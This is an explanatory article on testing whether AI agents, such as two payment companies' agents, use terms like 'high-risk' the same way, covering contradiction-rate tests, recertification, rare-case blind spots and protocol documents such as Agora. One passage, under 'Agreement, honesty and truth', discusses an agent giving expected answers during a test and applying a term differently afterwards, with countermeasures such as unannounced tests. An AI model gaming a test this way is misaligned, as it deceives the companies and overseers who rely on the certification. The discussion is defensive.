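The other experiment used the two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned to diverge. The task was content moderation, with six terms: *harmful*, *misleading*, *sensitive*, *spam*, *benign* and *escalate*. Each copy had learned from 150 labelled examples. The researchers tested the terms on 120 invented scenarios, with a threshold of 6%, and then measured disagreement on 50 others.

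Only *benign* and *sensitive* passed, with observed contradiction rates of 0% and 2%. Disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with these two. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

A moderation system can hardly do without *harmful* and *escalate*, the terms that failed, just as the payment agents cannot do without "high-risk". Removing a contested word from the vocabulary reduces measured disagreement, but someone still has to make the decision the agents needed it for. When a term fails the test, the cases that depend on it would probably go to a person until the agents agree.

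Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment or tried the procedure on large models from different developers. A labelling study gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a paper on how stored information about users affects a model's reasoning, three large models sorted reasoning steps into categories and subcategories. Pairs of models chose the same label only 34–48% of the time under the original scheme and 75–80% under a refined one.

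The models were not fully consistent with themselves either. When each labelled the same material twice, with the usual randomness in its answers, the two sets of labels matched 82–91% of the time. Choosing among many labels is harder than answering yes or no, so these figures do not translate directly into contradiction rates. But if a payment agent contradicts itself on 5% of transfers, it is unlikely to pass a 5% test against any other agent. It would make sense to test each agent against itself first to see how much of the disagreement is noise. The results with the refined scheme also suggest trying better definitions before giving up on a term.

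### Recertification and renegotiation

A certificate covers the two agents as they were on the day of the test. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore propose recertification, which repeats the test at intervals on a fresh sample of recent events and removes any term that no longer passes.

In a simulation of 50 rounds, one agent's use of a word changed at round 10. Without retesting, disagreement on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With retesting, the procedure removed the affected word and disagreement returned to about 2%, while the average vocabulary shrank from 4.4 words to 3.5.

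The average of 4.6% is still below the 5% threshold, so a company that watched only the overall rate might not notice anything wrong. Each term needs its own test, because if one of the 4.4 words had changed and the agents used all of them equally often, that word's contradiction rate would be about 13%.

A few large tests are better than many small ones, because each retest is another chance for a good term to fail. A term with a true contradiction rate of 1% has a 59% chance of passing 52 comparisons without a contradiction, but only a 7% chance of passing five such tests in a row. If each test instead uses 147 comparisons and allows up to three contradictions, the chance of passing all five is 73%.

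How often to retest depends on how often the agents and their work change. Schoenegger and colleagues recommend more frequent tests where models are updated quickly. The payment companies would have reason to retest whenever either one replaces a model, edits its instructions or starts handling a new kind of account, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

Two agents should not take regular use of a term as a sign that they still apply it alike. A word can spread widely among agents even where word use in general is unstable. This happened on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents that Lin and colleagues studied, where more than 521 agents in over 80 communities adopted *crustafarian* for followers of a religious movement that agents had founded.

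Recertification can only remove terms. To restore them, Schoenegger and colleagues propose renegotiation, in which one agent adopts the other's use of a term and both retake the test. The agent with more decided verdicts sets the standard, on the grounds that it has more precedent. In the simulation, renegotiation brought the vocabulary back up to 4.0 words.

The researchers describe renegotiation as only a sketch, and their rule for choosing the standard is questionable because an agent that rarely stays neutral has more decided verdicts but may be overconfident. For a term in a contract, the companies should decide which use is right. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A term with a true rate of 5% has a 51% chance of passing at least once in ten tries of 52 comparisons each, so the companies would need to limit the number of attempts or demand more evidence each time.

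### When most cases are easy

The contradiction rate counts agreement that a transfer is not high-risk the same as agreement that it is. This can hide a serious problem when a term applies to few cases. Suppose two payment agents each mark 1% of transfers as high-risk, but never the same ones. They contradict each other on only 2% of transfers, so "high-risk" has a 66% chance of passing the test with 147 comparisons, even though the agents never agree that a transfer is high-risk.

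The companies could avoid this by including many suspicious and borderline transfers in the test, or by calculating a separate contradiction rate for transfers that at least one agent flags. The published procedure includes neither step.

Neutral verdicts can also hide differences, because the procedure does not record a contradiction when one agent takes a position and the other stays neutral. With a coverage floor of 10%, this can happen on up to 90% of the events on which at least one agent takes a position. If the payment system lets a transfer through unless an agent flags it, a neutral verdict has the same effect as a dissent, so the companies should count it as one.

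### Future cases and larger systems

The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. One agent might flag payments over $10,000, while the other flags payments to new recipients. If every large payment in the test goes to a new recipient and every small one to an existing recipient, the agents will agree throughout the test. They will disagree on the first large payment to an existing recipient. For the same reason, a sample of 52 nearly identical transfers provides much less evidence than 52 different ones.

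The companies can test "high-risk" as a single term, since the calculation works for phrases as well as words. Certifying *high* and *risk* separately would not be enough. Schoenegger and colleagues also point out that *sensitive* may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. A term like this needs a separate test, with its own sample, for each kind of use.

Errors also add up when a decision uses several terms. If a rule depends on three certified terms and the agents contradict each other on 5% of cases for each term, they could reach different conclusions in up to 15% of cases. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2–5% where safety matters. At 5%, a system that handles 1,000 transfers a day could produce 50 contradictions a day. A threshold of 1% requires 268 comparisons without a contradiction, or 299 with the exact method.

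The procedure compares two agents at a time, and two agents that each agree closely with a third may agree less closely with each other. If agents A and B contradict each other on 5% of cases, and B and C do so on another 5%, A and C may contradict each other on 10%. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but each agent has to judge each event only once, and software can then compare all the pairs.

*Lexical Consensus* (2026) treats agreement as a property of the whole group. Several agents label the same image, and the group accepts a label if at least 70% of them choose it. This test scales easily but is much weaker than requiring every pair of agents to agree. If ten agents split seven to three, the group accepts the majority's label, even though 21 of the 45 pairs disagree.

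### Agreement, honesty and truth

*Lexical Consensus* also compares the accepted labels with the correct ones, which the certification procedure does not do. Two payment agents could agree on every transfer because both overlook the same kind of fraud. The risk is greater if both companies use the same underlying model, since the agents may then share its mistakes. The companies can check for shared errors by including transfers that their own staff have already judged. If both agents often disagree with the staff, a high rate of agreement between them is little reassurance.

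The procedure also relies on honest verdicts, but an agent could give the expected answers during a test and apply the term differently afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues thought in February 2026 that this was probably beyond the models of the time, because an agent would have to recognise the test, foresee its consequences and keep up the deception. Their assessment gives little reason to trust newer models. An agent might also behave differently without intending to deceive, for instance because test questions look unlike its normal work.

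The researchers suggest unannounced tests and reserved events that the agents have not seen. The companies could go further and have one agent judge actual transfers on which the other's verdicts are already on record. The agent that judged first then has no separate test to recognise.

### Fixing meanings in a protocol document

Another approach is to leave less to interpretation from the start. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presented Agora, a system in which agents negotiate and then reuse a written document that fixes the form and meaning of their messages.

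In their demonstration, an agent for a London tour company repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two first exchanged ordinary sentences, then agreed on a format. Each request contained a place and a date, and each reply contained the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of the words *sunny*, *cloudy*, *rainy* or *snowy*. Each agent then wrote a short program to handle its side, so the exchange no longer needed a language model.

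Agora identifies each document by its hash, a code that software computes from the exact text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an agent that receives a message can check that it has the same document as the sender. This would prevent the mismatched versions that Chethan found in a factory system. It is also safer than a version number, which someone may forget to update.

Negotiating the weather document and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average, so the agents recovered the initial expense by the third exchange. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 without it. These figures don't measure how often the agents misunderstood each other.

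A document like this works best for quantities. Once both agents record temperature in Celsius, replacing one agent's model should not change what "11" means. The four weather words are less secure, because the document limits the choice to these four but does not specify whether a day with a little drizzle is *cloudy* or *rainy*, and a new weather agent might classify such a day differently. A field called "risk", with the values "high" and "low", would leave the payment agents with their original problem.

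A more recent design does not use language models to read shared records. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026), a company white paper from November, describes short documents that contain rules for reading a record, such as who may approve a draft and in what order. Each party runs the rules on its own computer. The same document and the same entries always give the same result, and a party that cannot open an entry gets the value "unknown" instead of a guess. As in Agora, a hash identifies each document.

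Such rules could enforce a $10,000 threshold whichever models the companies used, but a person or agent would still have to judge whether a transfer shows signs of fraud and record the answer. The white paper describes a design and includes no experiment on how well parties agree about such entries.

Few existing systems would help with the part that requires judgment. *Beyond Message Passing* examined 18 agent protocols and found that most offered little support for clarifying a request or checking that both sides understood it the same way. An agent can ask for clarification when it notices an ambiguity, such as which Springfield a traveller means, but it has no reason to ask if it and the other agent are each confident about what "high-risk" means, even when they understand the term differently.

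The payment companies could therefore leave amounts and dates to ordinary software and test the agents only on the conditions that need judgment. With fewer terms to test, they could use several hundred varied transfers for each one.
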